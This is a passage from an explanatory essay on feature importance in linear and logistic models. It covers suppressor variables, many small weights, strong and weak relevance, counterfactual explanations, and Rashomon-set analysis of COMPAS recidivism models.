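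These scores show that shuffling is a poor guide to which pixels are associated with the class. They are not evidence that shuffling misdescribes the regression, which does lose accuracy when the distractor pixels are shuffled. The benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it contains signal. The highest-scoring methods measure how a pixel varies with the model's output, which in these data is nearly equivalent to measuring whether it contains signal.

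Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors on explanations outside such benchmarks is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Exact results for two features

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced simulation with formulas. In their problem the outcome is −1 or 1, x₁ is the outcome plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and x₂ is pure noise with standard deviation s₂. The two noises have a correlation of c. The best classifier has coefficients in the ratio

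1 : −c·s₁/s₂

If the noises have equal spread and a correlation of 0.1, the coefficient of x₂ is a tenth the size of the coefficient of x₁. A feature with a small coefficient may therefore be cancelling a little of the noise in another feature or providing a little information about the outcome, and the coefficient alone doesn't show which.

Whenever the noises are correlated, x₂ gets a nonzero score from the weights, blanking, shuffling, LIME, the usual forms of SHAP and integrated gradients (a method that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline input). Shuffling x₂ raises the squared error by exactly twice as much as blanking it. The suppressor also appears in counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision. For the model x₁ − x₂, that change moves both features by the same amount in opposite directions. In the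 medical version, changing the recorded sex could reverse the model's diagnosis without changing whether the patient has the disease.

The activation pattern gives x₂ a score of zero. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit among features. One version of this rule calculates each feature's share of the explained variance by multiplying its weight by its correlation with the outcome. This version also gives x₂ a score of zero, because x₂ is uncorrelated with the outcome, so x₁ receives all the credit for an improvement that required both features.

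The paper warns that looking only at the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice as large as the informative feature's. This warning applies to raw weights, which depend on units. In this two-feature problem, x₁ always has the larger standardised coefficient. But with more features, a suppressor can rank first even after standardising. If two sensors both recorded s + d and the model split the weight equally between them, the standardised coefficients would be 0.71, 0.71 and −1, and the noise sensor would rank first.

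### Nonlinear models

A nonlinear model has no single list of weights to correct, so *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method that applies the correction separately around each prediction. PatternLocal first fits a simple linear model near the case in question, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with the simple model's output across real training examples, counting nearby examples more heavily. It uses this output rather than the true outcome because measuring against the true outcome would explain the task instead of the model.

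A toy example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise and the outcome is the sign of the product s₁s₂. The ideal classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which uses x₃ to remove the noise from both signals before multiplying them. LIME gives x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gives it almost none.

On synthetic images with nonlinear patterns, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods. But when the shapes could move and rotate against smooth noise, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the model. Its results on brain scans with artificial lesions were weaker than you would expect from the paper's conclusion that it consistently outperforms existing methods. One measure was how far the importance would have to move to match the true lesions. PatternLocal scored 0.166, better than LIME at 0.171 but worse than the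 seven other methods, the best of which scored 0.101. It had the lowest distance when only the highest-scoring regions counted, but even then five methods placed a larger share of their importance on the lesions on average. The researchers also tuned the methods' settings against the known answers, which an analyst with real data would not have.

### The argument for requiring association

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) defend the statistical association property, the rule that an important feature must be associated with the outcome. The rule doesn't require a method to highlight every associated feature.

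The argument against calling such a feature important is that people may use its score to draw conclusions about the world that the score doesn't support. A doctor may reject a good model because it highlights something known to be unrelated to the disease. A scientist looking for new causes of a disease may pursue a suppressor. Someone looking for a treatment may choose a variable that changes the prediction but not the patient's health.

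Haufe and colleagues also apply the argument to discrimination. If a hiring model has a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex, the model may be using a link between sex and job performance, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature. The running example illustrates the second possibility. The full model's output, x₁ − x₂, is independent of x₂. If a rule barred the model from using x₂, its output would be x₁, which has a correlation of 0.71 with x₂, so removing the attribute would make the predictions statistically dependent on it.

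In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper whose 49 authors include Haufe, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a broader complaint. They say that explanation methods describe the model by default, but that users often take the results as facts about the world. They don't accept the defense that developers promised only to describe the model, because a field that seeks the trust of doctors and regulators can't also claim to be unconcerned with the world.

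However, requiring every feature to be associated with the outcome excludes too much. In the toy example for PatternLocal, x₁ and x₂ resemble the two coin flips described earlier, since neither is associated with the outcome on its own. The requirement would rule out all three features of a perfect classifier. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in nonlinear problems the information may lie entirely in the dependencies between features, and they leave a better definition to future work. This gap matters for scientific discovery because one hope Haufe and colleagues mention is to find diseases caused by complex interactions between genes.

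### The reply: an explanation should report what the model computes

On the opposing view, a score meant to explain a model should describe its computation, and the model in the running example computes x₁ − x₂. Giving x₂ an importance of zero would suggest that the model could do without it, when removing it would lower accuracy by 25 percentage points. It would also hide the risk of sensor drift. If the sensor for x₂ read one unit too high, the model would predict "yes" only when s was above 1, and its accuracy would fall to 66%.

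Critics of interpreting raw weights accept that it can be useful to know which features a model uses. *Explainable AI needs formalization* says that developers need to know this to prune unused features. *Parameter interpretation, regularization and source localization in multivariate linear models* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014), a companion to the original correction, says that the weights indicate which measurement channels help to isolate the signal. Afroogh and colleagues want to keep the analysis of models, which they call "model-centered interpretability", for debugging and safety, as long as nobody presents the results as explanations of the world.

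The remaining dispute is about which changes to a feature should count. Haufe and colleagues doubt that a model "uses" the suppressor x₂ when x₁ equals the outcome minus x₂ and the model adds x₂ back. They write that interventions on x₂ would not affect the output. That is true only if x₁ changes as well, as it would if the intervention happened before anyone measured x₁. In the running example, one more unit of noise likewise raises both features and leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged. But if someone edits only the recorded value of x₂, the output changes by the full amount of the edit.

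Wilming and colleagues object that changing only one of two correlated features creates inputs unlike the training data, so the result reveals little about the model in normal use. The objection is fair when such edits are used to describe typical behaviour, but it is weaker against the claim that the model uses x₂, because the retrained model, which receives only real values of x₁, also loses 25 points. Such inputs can also occur in practice when a single sensor fails.

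The reply is therefore right about what the model uses. The association requirement is also a sensible safeguard, at least in linear problems, for anyone drawing conclusions about the outcome from a single feature. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that are both influential and associated with the outcome. In the running example, this would discard x₂ and hide how the model achieves its accuracy. Reporting the coefficient and the pattern score side by side would be more informative, since a coefficient of −1 with a pattern score of 0 identifies x₂ as a suppressor.

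## Many small weights that add up

The models so far had two or three features, so an analyst could examine each weight separately. A text classifier can have tens of thousands of features. In the common "bag-of-words" format, every word in the dictionary is a feature that records whether, or how often, the word occurs in a document (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010, *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*).

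Suppose hundreds of words in such a classifier each have a coefficient of 0.1. Each word may add a little information of its own, or the words may all carry the same information, like the words of a standard email footer. The coefficients are the same in both cases, but removing the words has very different effects.

### 400 independent weak features

Take a model with one strong feature and 400 weak ones:

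log-odds = 2·x₀ + 0.1·(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₀₀)

The features are independent and standard normal. Real word counts are mostly zero, but this assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. As in the two-feature example, the outcomes follow the model's own probabilities. The model is right in 82.8% of cases.

The variances of independent terms add. The strong feature contributes 2² = 4 to the variance of the log-odds, and each weak feature contributes 0.1² = 0.01. The 400 weak features together also contribute 4, half of the total.

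If we set some features to their mean of 0, the share of decisions that flip is again an angle divided by π, here arcsin(√r), where r is the removed features' share of the variance. For one weak feature, r is 0.01/8, so about 1.1% of decisions flip. For all 400 weak features together, r is one half, so 25% flip, the same share as when we remove the strong feature.

Removing one weak feature lowers accuracy by only about 0.035 percentage points, but removing all 400 lowers it by 12.2 points. In a test set of 10,000 cases, removing one weak feature would mean three or four fewer correct answers, give or take 11. An analyst who tested the features one at a time would find no clear effect for almost any of them, and might wrongly conclude that all 400 could be removed.

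Adding up the separate results also gives the wrong answer for the group, since 400 times 1.1% is 440% of all decisions. The weak features partly cancel one another, so their total has a standard deviation of 2, only 20 times that of a single feature. The accuracy losses come closer to adding up (400 × 0.035 = 14 points, against 12.2 for the whole group), because for small contributions the loss grows with the variance. Removing the whole group is the safest way to find out what it does.

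### Why the strong coefficient shrinks after retraining

If the analyst deletes all 400 weak features and refits the model, the coefficient of x₀ falls from 2 to about 1.3, even though x₀ is independent of the deleted features. In a linear regression, the coefficient would stay at 2.

The cause is the S-shaped curve. When x₀ is 1 and the weak features add up to zero, the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 88%. But the weak features vary, and in about two thirds of the cases where x₀ is 1, the log-odds lie between 0 and 4. At 0 the probability is 50%, which is 38 points lower, while at 4 it is 98%, only 10 points higher. The low cases therefore lower the average more than the high cases raise it, and the average probability is 77.5%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.24 instead of 2.

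A model that receives only x₀ fits these averages with a smaller coefficient. A common approximation divides the old coefficient by √(1 + 0.35·v), where v is the variance of the omitted part of the log-odds. Here the old coefficient is 2 and v is 4, so the new coefficient is 2/√2.4, or about 1.3.

Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026), following Judea Pearl, calls a measure of association collapsible if its value in the whole population equals the average of its values within the groups formed by another, independent variable. The odds ratio, which is e to the power of a logistic coefficient, doesn't meet this condition. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example with two equal-sized groups of patients. A treatment raises the probability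 of the outcome from 50% to 83% in one group and from 91% to 98% in the other, which multiplies the odds by 5 in each. In the two groups combined, the probability rises from 70.5% to 90.7%, and the odds ratio is only 4.1.

How much a coefficient shrinks depends on which variables the model omits. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), a coefficient of 1 falls to 0.791 when the model omits a yes-or-no variable that separates people with a baseline risk of 18% from those with a risk of 62%. A wider gap between those risks would shrink the coefficient further. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) adds that noncollapsibility moves an estimate towards no effect but never past it, and that a large change requires both a strong effect and large differences in risk.

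Estimated odds ratios also depend on the population. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) reports a simulation in which a treatment's coefficient is always 1, but the estimated odds ratios rise over time because another variable becomes less spread out.

A smaller coefficient after retraining therefore doesn't mean that the model relies less on x₀, which is now its only feature. The retrained model makes the same decisions as the old model with the weak features blanked, since both predict "yes" whenever x₀ is above 0, and both are right 70.6% of the time. Retraining corrects only the predicted probabilities, because the old coefficient would give 88% to cases that turn out positive 77.5% of the time. Comparing coefficient sizes between models with different features can be misleading for the same reason.

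According to *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024), adding useful covariates makes the estimated odds ratio less precise but the test for a treatment effect more powerful. This apparent paradox has confused researchers and used to deter them from adding covariates. It happens because models with and without covariates estimate different quantities, and the quantity is generally larger in the model with covariates.

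### Twenty copies of one feature

Suppose 20 words always occur together, so their features have the same value, c. If the log-odds should be 2c, the model can produce them by giving one feature a weight of 2 and the rest 0, by giving each feature a weight of 0.1, or by using any other weights that add up to 2. All of these choices fit the data equally well because they produce the same predictions.

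An L2 penalty favours splitting the weight equally among identical features. If 20 copies of a feature share a total weight of 2, giving each copy 0.1 makes the sum of squared weights 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, the smallest possible, while putting all the weight on one copy makes it 4. Under an L1 penalty, both splits have the same total of 2. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove for linear regression that any strictly convex penalty, such as L2, gives identical features equal coefficients, while the L1 solution isn't unique. The same reasoning applies to logistic regression, since the copies affect the log-odds only through the sum of their weights.

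Under L2, each of k copies of a feature gets slightly more than 1/k of the coefficient that one copy would get alone. Friedman and colleagues give the share as 1/k, but splitting a total weight B equally over k copies reduces the sum of squared weights from B² to B²/k, which weakens the penalty on the feature. The difference is negligible when the penalty is light.

They also write that the L1 penalty tends to pick one of several highly correlated features and ignore the rest. Their example is a leukaemia dataset with 3,571 gene measurements from 72 patients. The L1 model can keep at most 72 genes, while the L2 model gives every gene a nonzero coefficient, though these are much smaller than the L1 model's. The limit of 72 comes from the number of patients, not the number of genes related to the disease. A zero from an L1 model is therefore weak evidence that a gene is uninformative, just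 as a small weight from an L2 model is weak evidence that a gene's contribution is small.

Retraining separates the copies from the independent features. If the analyst deletes one copy, the other 19 get about 0.105 each and the predictions hardly change. A single remaining copy can carry the full weight of 2. The loss comes all at once when the last copy goes:

| Features deleted before retraining | Accuracy lost with 400 independent features (points) | Accuracy lost with 20 copies (points) |
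|---|---|---|
| One | 0.035 | 0 |
| Half | 6.3 | 0 |
| All | 12.2 | 27.8 |

The model with 20 copies has no other features, so its accuracy falls from about 78% to 50%, which is chance. Removing one feature at a time gives nearly the same result in both columns. An analyst with an ordinary test set could not tell 0.035 from 0, but removing half the features makes the difference obvious.

Blanking copies in the fixed model is less informative here. Setting 19 of the 20 copies to 0 changes the log-odds from 2c to 0.1c. The sign doesn't change, so every decision stays the same, though the probabilities move close to 50%.

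### Strong and weak relevance

Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, define two terms that capture this distinction. Let Xᵢ be a feature, Sᵢ all the other features and Y the outcome. Xᵢ is strongly relevant if, for some values that can occur,

P(Y | Xᵢ, Sᵢ) ≠ P(Y | Sᵢ)

A feature Xᵢ is strongly relevant if it adds information to that in all the other features combined. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information to some smaller set of the others. If it never adds any, it is irrelevant.

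A feature is strongly relevant if the other features can't replace it, however small its effect. Each of the 400 independent features is therefore strongly relevant despite its weight of 0.1, and so can be a word that affects one document in a million. Each of the 20 copies is only weakly relevant because the others can replace it, although together the copies determine every prediction. Even the most informative word becomes weakly relevant if its column is duplicated.

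Kohavi and John's main example has five yes-or-no features. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ the opposite of X₃. The outcome is "yes" when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is "yes". X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. They note that a similar redundancy arises whenever an analyst turns a category such as colour into one yes-or-no feature per colour, since any one of these features can be worked out from the rest.

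They also describe a feature as strongly relevant if an optimal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, performs worse without it. The two definitions can differ if performance means accuracy. A feature that only moves the probability between 80% and 90% satisfies the formula, but removing it would not change any decisions.

Both terms describe the data, not a fitted model. Kohavi and John show that a real learning method may do better without a relevant feature. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when X₃ is "yes" or when X₁ and X₂ both are. All three features are relevant, but a method that can only learn rules of the form "A and B and C" does best with X₃ alone, which is right 87.5% of the time. A method may also need an irrelevant feature. A feature that always equals 1 carries no information, but a linear classifier without an intercept may need to give it a nonzero weight to put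 its threshold in the right place.

### Weak features that outweigh a strong one

In the first example, the weak features matched the strong one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the weak features dominate the strong one. The outcome y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1.

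With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the outcome only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03·y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the outcome 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

The correct logistic regression for these data can be worked out from the probabilities. Its coefficient is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, for the strong feature and 2η, or 0.06, for each weak feature. The strong feature ranks first, with a coefficient 49 times as large as each weak feature's. Standardising wouldn't change the ranking, because all the features have a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. Yet the weak features together typically contribute about 18, give or take 6, to the log-odds in the direction of the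 true outcome, while the strong one contributes 2.94 in either direction. When the strong feature is wrong, the weak ones outweigh it 99.4% of the time.

The full model is about 99.95% accurate. Deleting the top-ranked feature lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, while deleting the 10,000 lowest-ranked features lowers it by about five points. Ranking features by coefficient correctly orders them by individual importance here, but using that ranking to decide which part of the model to keep would lead to the wrong choice.

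The paper itself is about deliberate manipulation. An attacker who can shift every weak feature by 2η (0.06 standard deviations in this example) can move the average from 0.03·y to −0.03·y. A classifier that uses the average is then right less than 1% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for support vector machines, a common linear classifier, and say that the proof adapts easily to logistic regression. Their theorem requires slightly more informative weak features, with η at least 4/√d.

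They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. It gave nonzero weights even to pixels that had almost no correlation with the digit. Its test accuracy was 92.1%, but only about 15% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to a fifth of the range from black to white. This confirms that small changes to many pixels can together have a large effect. It doesn't show that every small weight was useful, and they acknowledge that some may have come from chance correlations in the training data.

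### How few words can change one decision

A model may depend on thousands of small weights overall, but a few features can be enough to explain a single decision. Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* defines an explanation as a set of words whose removal from a document changes its class, when removing only some of them would not. Such a set is a type of counterfactual explanation.

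For a linear model, the smallest set is easy to find by multiplying each word's weight by its value in the document, then removing words in order, largest product first, until the class changes. No smaller set can change the class, because removing the words with the largest products lowers the score at least as much as removing any other set of the same size. The logistic function preserves the order of the scores, so the method also works for logistic regression.

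Martens and Provost tested it on a classifier that helps advertisers avoid pages with adult content. The data contained 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words, and a linear support vector machine classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly. More than half of the test pages that the model labelled as adult had an explanation of fewer than 24 words, and almost all had one of fewer than 36. One page needed only four words: "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult".

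However, the words differed greatly from page to page, and the explanations for 100 pages contained 810 different words. Even the 2,000 words with the largest weights did not contain a complete explanation for half of the pages. "Welcome" had the largest weight, which makes sense because many adult sites have an entrance page, but more than 700 words ranked above "porn". A list of the top 20 weights would therefore have been a poor guide to individual decisions, even though each decision had a fairly short explanation.

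Features left out of a short explanation can still affect the decision. In the model with 400 weak features, suppose the strong feature is 0 and the weak ones add up to log-odds of 1.9, about the median distance from the boundary. Some of the 400 will have values above 2, and each of those contributes more than 0.2. Resetting about eight of them would reverse the decision, but the other 392 helped to keep the total close enough to the boundary for eight to be enough.

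Martens and Provost found many explanations for some pages and concluded that the evidence was often redundant. They also found pages that the model classified by combining many weak signals. A search limited to 30 words could fail to find an explanation for these pages.

### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, turned the size of such sets into a score for tables of data, where zero may not mean "absent". They replace a feature with a reference value, such as its average or its most common value. The score has two main versions:

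- SEV− starts from the actual case and counts the fewest features that must move to their reference values to turn a positive prediction negative.
- SEV+ starts from the reference values and counts the fewest features that must take the case's actual values to turn the prediction positive.

In one of the paper's loan examples, changing only the loan amount makes a typical applicant a high risk, so SEV+ is 1. But the actual applicant also rents and has only a high-school education, and would still be a high risk with a smaller loan. Reversing that prediction takes two changes, so SEV− is 2.

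On six real datasets, the average SEV− of an L2 logistic regression ranged from 1.16 for deaths in intensive care to 2.76 for home equity lines of credit. When predicting high incomes from 107 features, the L1 model set 87.9% of its coefficients to zero and the L2 model only 0.09%, yet their average SEV− was almost the same, at 1.13 and 1.18. So most of the small weights in the L2 model made little difference to how many features someone would have to reset.

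The direction of the test can matter more than the penalty. In the intensive-care model, resetting about one feature was usually enough to reverse a prediction of death, but changing a typical patient into one predicted to die took an average of 4.27 features. The claim that a decision depends on one feature may therefore hold only when the test starts from the patient rather than from the average.

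Sun and colleagues also trained models to have low scores. They say that this doesn't sacrifice accuracy, and their results mostly support this, but there are exceptions. For the home credit data, SEV− fell from 2.76 to 1.14 while accuracy fell from 71% to 68%. For hospital readmissions among people with diabetes, SEV− fell from 1.53 to 1.00 and accuracy from 62% to 56%.

The score is also limited when features are duplicated. In the model with 20 copies, resetting 19 of them leaves the log-odds on the same side of zero, so reversing a positive prediction requires resetting all 20, and SEV− is 20. The case with 400 independent features needed only about eight resets. By this score, a decision based on a single fact looks more complicated than one that combines hundreds, unless the analyst groups the copies and resets them together.

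## Equally accurate recidivism models that rely on different features

The same data often support many models that predict almost equally well, and these models can give a feature very different weights. An analyst who examines only one of them therefore can't tell whether good predictions require the feature or that model happens to use it.

The problem arose in a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race or on proxies for it. Dong and Rudin (2020) object in *Variable Importance Clouds* that another model without race might have fitted the scores just as well.

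The study uses the same dataset of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its models predict whether a defendant reoffended within two years from six yes-or-no features: being under 20, being Black, being male, having a prior offence, having a juvenile offence, and the current charge. Because the models predict reoffending and not the COMPAS score, the study can show what good recidivism models rely on, but it can't settle what COMPAS relies on.

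### Finding the near-optimal models

Dong and Rudin count a logistic regression as good if its log loss L satisfies

L ≤ (1 + ε)·L*

where L* is the lowest loss that any logistic regression achieves on the data and ε is a tolerance chosen by the analyst. Researchers call the good models a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

The set contains infinitely many models, so Dong and Rudin approximated it by sampling. They fitted the best model, drew 500 sets of coefficients at random from a box around it, and discarded the ones whose loss was too high, about a quarter of them. They then fitted an ellipsoid to the remaining points using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points are most spread out. Next they sampled from a slightly larger ellipsoid, again discarded the points whose loss was too high,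 and repeated this until the boundary stabilized.

### Reliance on race and prior offences

Permutation importance, the score from the earlier shuffling test, is the rise in a fixed model's error when an analyst shuffles one feature's values across people. For a yes-or-no feature, a formula can replace the shuffling. If a share p of the defendants are Black, the average loss after shuffling race is p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₀, where L₁ is the loss when every defendant is listed as Black and L₀ is the loss when none are.

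Dong and Rudin report the loss after shuffling a feature's values divided by the loss before, so a ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on that feature. The earlier model with coefficients of 2 and 0.1 has ratios of about 2.3 and 1.003.

Among the good recidivism models, the ratio for race ranged from 1 to about 1.05, and the ratio for prior offences from 1 to about 1.13. Age had about the same range as race, and gender had the lowest maximum of the four plotted features. For each feature, at least one good model had a ratio of about 1. Few models did for prior offences, but many did for gender. A good model therefore doesn't have to rely on race, though some good models do.

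The two ranges are also connected. In models with a ratio near 1.05 for race, the ratio for prior offences was between 1.025 and 1.075. In models with a ratio near 1.13 for prior offences, the ratio for race was lower. Dong and Rudin conclude that a model that relies less on prior offences must rely more on race to stay equally accurate. Their plot doesn't support that conclusion, because the edge they point to shows the most a model can rely on race for a given reliance on prior offences, and the conclusion depends on the least it can. A model could also make up the difference with age or juvenile offences.

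The exact ranges call for some caution too, because Dong and Rudin don't state the tolerance for this experiment, and a larger tolerance would widen every range. The features are also coarse, since one prior offence counts the same as twenty. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) found in *ArborEnum* that coarse yes-or-no coding can make a search for good decision trees miss important features. When Dong and Rudin repeated their analysis with decision trees, prior offences still ranked first, but gender now came above age.

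### A formula for permutation importance

For a linear model with squared error, the effect of shuffling follows from the coefficients and covariances. Suppose that the outcome y and all the features have a mean of zero. Write the prediction as b_j·x_j + r, where r is the rest of the prediction. The mean squared error before shuffling is

E[(y − r)²] − 2·b_j·Cov(y − r, x_j) + b_j²·Var(x_j)

Shuffling keeps the variance of x_j but removes its covariance with y and r, so the middle term disappears. The error therefore rises by

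2·b_j·[Cov(y, x_j) − Cov(x_j, r)]

If the model is correctly specified, y − r equals b_j·x_j plus noise unrelated to x_j. The bracket is then b_j·Var(x_j), and the rise is 2·b_j²·Var(x_j), which is twice the square of the standardised coefficient. Standardised coefficients of 2 and 0.1 give rises of 8 and 0.02, so a 20-fold difference in the coefficient becomes a 400-fold difference in reliance.

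The factor of 400 also holds for log loss in the two-feature logistic regression. With independent normal features, shuffling feature j raises the log loss by b_j² times the average of p(1 − p), an increase of about 0.6 for x₁ and 0.0015 for x₂.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that the squared-coefficient formula holds on the training data for any linear regression fitted by least squares, even if its features are correlated. This is because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature. For these models, shuffling ranks the features by the size of their standardised coefficients.

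### Models that share a coefficient but differ in reliance

Ranking features by their coefficients can fail for good models other than the least-squares fit. In Dong and Rudin's example, two features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and correlations of 0.4 and 0.5 with the outcome. All three variables have a standard deviation of 1. The best coefficients are 0.2 and 0.4, which give a squared error of 0.72. A 5% tolerance allows models with an error of up to 0.756.

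Dong and Rudin then look at the good models that give x₂ a coefficient of 0.5. Two such models have equal errors but rely on x₂ to different degrees:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of x₁ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Coefficient of x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared error | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Squared error after shuffling x₂ | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Reliance on x₂ (rise in error) | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In model B, the x₁ term already supplies some of the information in x₂. The covariance between x₂ and the rest of the prediction is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which lowers the bracketed term in the formula from 0.5 to 0.35. If the features were uncorrelated, this covariance would be zero, and models with the same coefficient on x₂ would have the same reliance on it.

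### Impossible records

Hooker and Mentch object that shuffling a feature can create impossible combinations of values. In a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The measured error then depends partly on how the model extrapolates to cases unlike any in its training data.

They tested this with ten features whose true effects were known. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked both above three other features with the same true coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. They propose two main remedies:

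- Conditional shuffling exchanges a feature's values only among people who match on the other features, or draws new values that fit those features.
- Refitting without the feature is the retraining test from the earlier examples. Lei and colleagues call it leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016).

Suppose an outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and both features have a standard deviation of 1. The three methods then give the following rises in squared error for x₁:

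| Method | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffling | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Conditional shuffling | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| Refitting without x₁ | 1.00 | 0.19 |

At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance of x₁ is independent of x₂, and both remedies measure only how much that part improves the model's predictions. Conditional shuffling gives twice the result of refitting because the shuffled model still uses x₁, with wrong values, while the refitted model leaves x₁ out. Hooker and Mentch prove that this factor of two holds approximately for least-squares regressions whenever the features are linearly related.

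### Replies to the objection

One reply is that extrapolation causes few problems for simple linear models because their slopes are the same everywhere. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, linear regressions still gave the correct feature ranking at a correlation of 0.9. The recidivism models are additive on the log-odds scale and have only six yes-or-no features, so the objection to them is weak.

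This protection disappears when a linear model includes products of features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted such a regression to house prices in Boston. Shuffling the feature for large-lot zoning raised the squared error by about 220, which made the model much worse than guessing the average price for every house, since that guess has a mean squared error of only 84, the variance of the prices. They then tried a restricted version that converts every feature to a normal scale, predicts the zoning feature from the others, and shuffles only the part left over. This raised the error by just 0.72.

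The larger figure correctly describes what would happen if a database error scrambled the zoning data, although Borgonovo and colleagues treat it as an artefact of extrapolation. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) lists finding the features that need precise measurement as one use of such tests. Different ways of restricting the shuffling also give different answers. A second restricted method from Borgonovo and colleagues still gave 54 for the same feature.

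Another reply is that the right method depends on the question. Chen and colleagues discuss a similar choice for SHAP scores in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argue that analysts should vary a feature independently of the others to explain the model, but preserve the correlations between features to learn about the data. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) quotes their view that the first option suits most applications, and criticises it for favouring explanations of the model without saying so.

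The remedies also have drawbacks. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that conditional shuffling can greatly understate the importance of correlated features, and that close matches become rare when there are many features. Close matches would be easy to find in the recidivism data, where the other five features have only 32 possible combinations.

Fisher and colleagues point out that refitting produces a second model, so it doesn't measure how much either model relies on the feature. They call the result "algorithm reliance" because the two models share only the fitting method. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* notes that LOCO also misses the value of a group of correlated features, as with the earlier copies that shared a weight. In the example above, refitting without x₁ or without x₂ raises the error by 0.19, but refitting without both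 raises it by 3.8.

### What one model does and what every good model must do

People often switch between three claims: that this model relies on a feature, that every good model must, and that some good model can. Permutation importance for one model is enough to support the first claim. An analyst needs the lowest reliance on the feature among all good models to show the second, and the highest reliance to show the third.

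Fisher and colleagues calculated both limits for models of the COMPAS score itself, using 3,373 of the Broward County defendants. They used a flexible type of regression and allowed losses up to about 10% above that of a reference model. The table gives the loss after shuffling divided by the original loss, except in the last row, where the refitted model's loss replaces the shuffled loss:

| | Race and sex | Age, number of prior offences and felony charge |
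|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Lowest among good models | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Highest among good models | 1.56 | 3.61 |
| Refitting without these features | 0.94 | 1.87 |

Every good model of the score relies on age, prior offences and the type of charge. A model can be good without relying on race or sex, and refitting without them slightly lowered the error on new cases. So the fact that one accurate model of COMPAS scores uses race doesn't show that COMPAS does. COMPAS may still use race, because the good models also include some whose loss rises by 56% when race and sex are shuffled. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role, and possibly none. They assume that at least one good model relies on these features as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies.

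Both limits depend on the tolerance. For logistic regression, some good model gives a feature a coefficient of zero exactly when refitting without that feature raises the loss by no more than the tolerance. Refitting therefore helps test whether every good model needs the feature, but it doesn't measure how much a particular model relies on it.

In their second experiment, Dong and Rudin used logistic regressions to predict whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. The ratio for never drinking coffee ranged from 1.19 to 1.31 across the good models, so they all relied on that feature. Sunny weather had a coefficient of 0.14 in the best model, but its ratio was 1.00 for every good model, so none relied on it noticeably.

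They also looked for the near-optimal model that relied least on whether the driver had no urgent destination. This feature's coefficient fell from 1.05 to 0.70 and its ratio from 1.10 to 1.06, while the total log loss rose by about 3%, from 2,296 to 2,366. That difference of 70 makes the observed answers e⁷⁰ times as probable under the best model. A near-optimal model therefore predicts almost as well as the best one in practice, but the data may still clearly favour the best one.

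### Rankings across many good models

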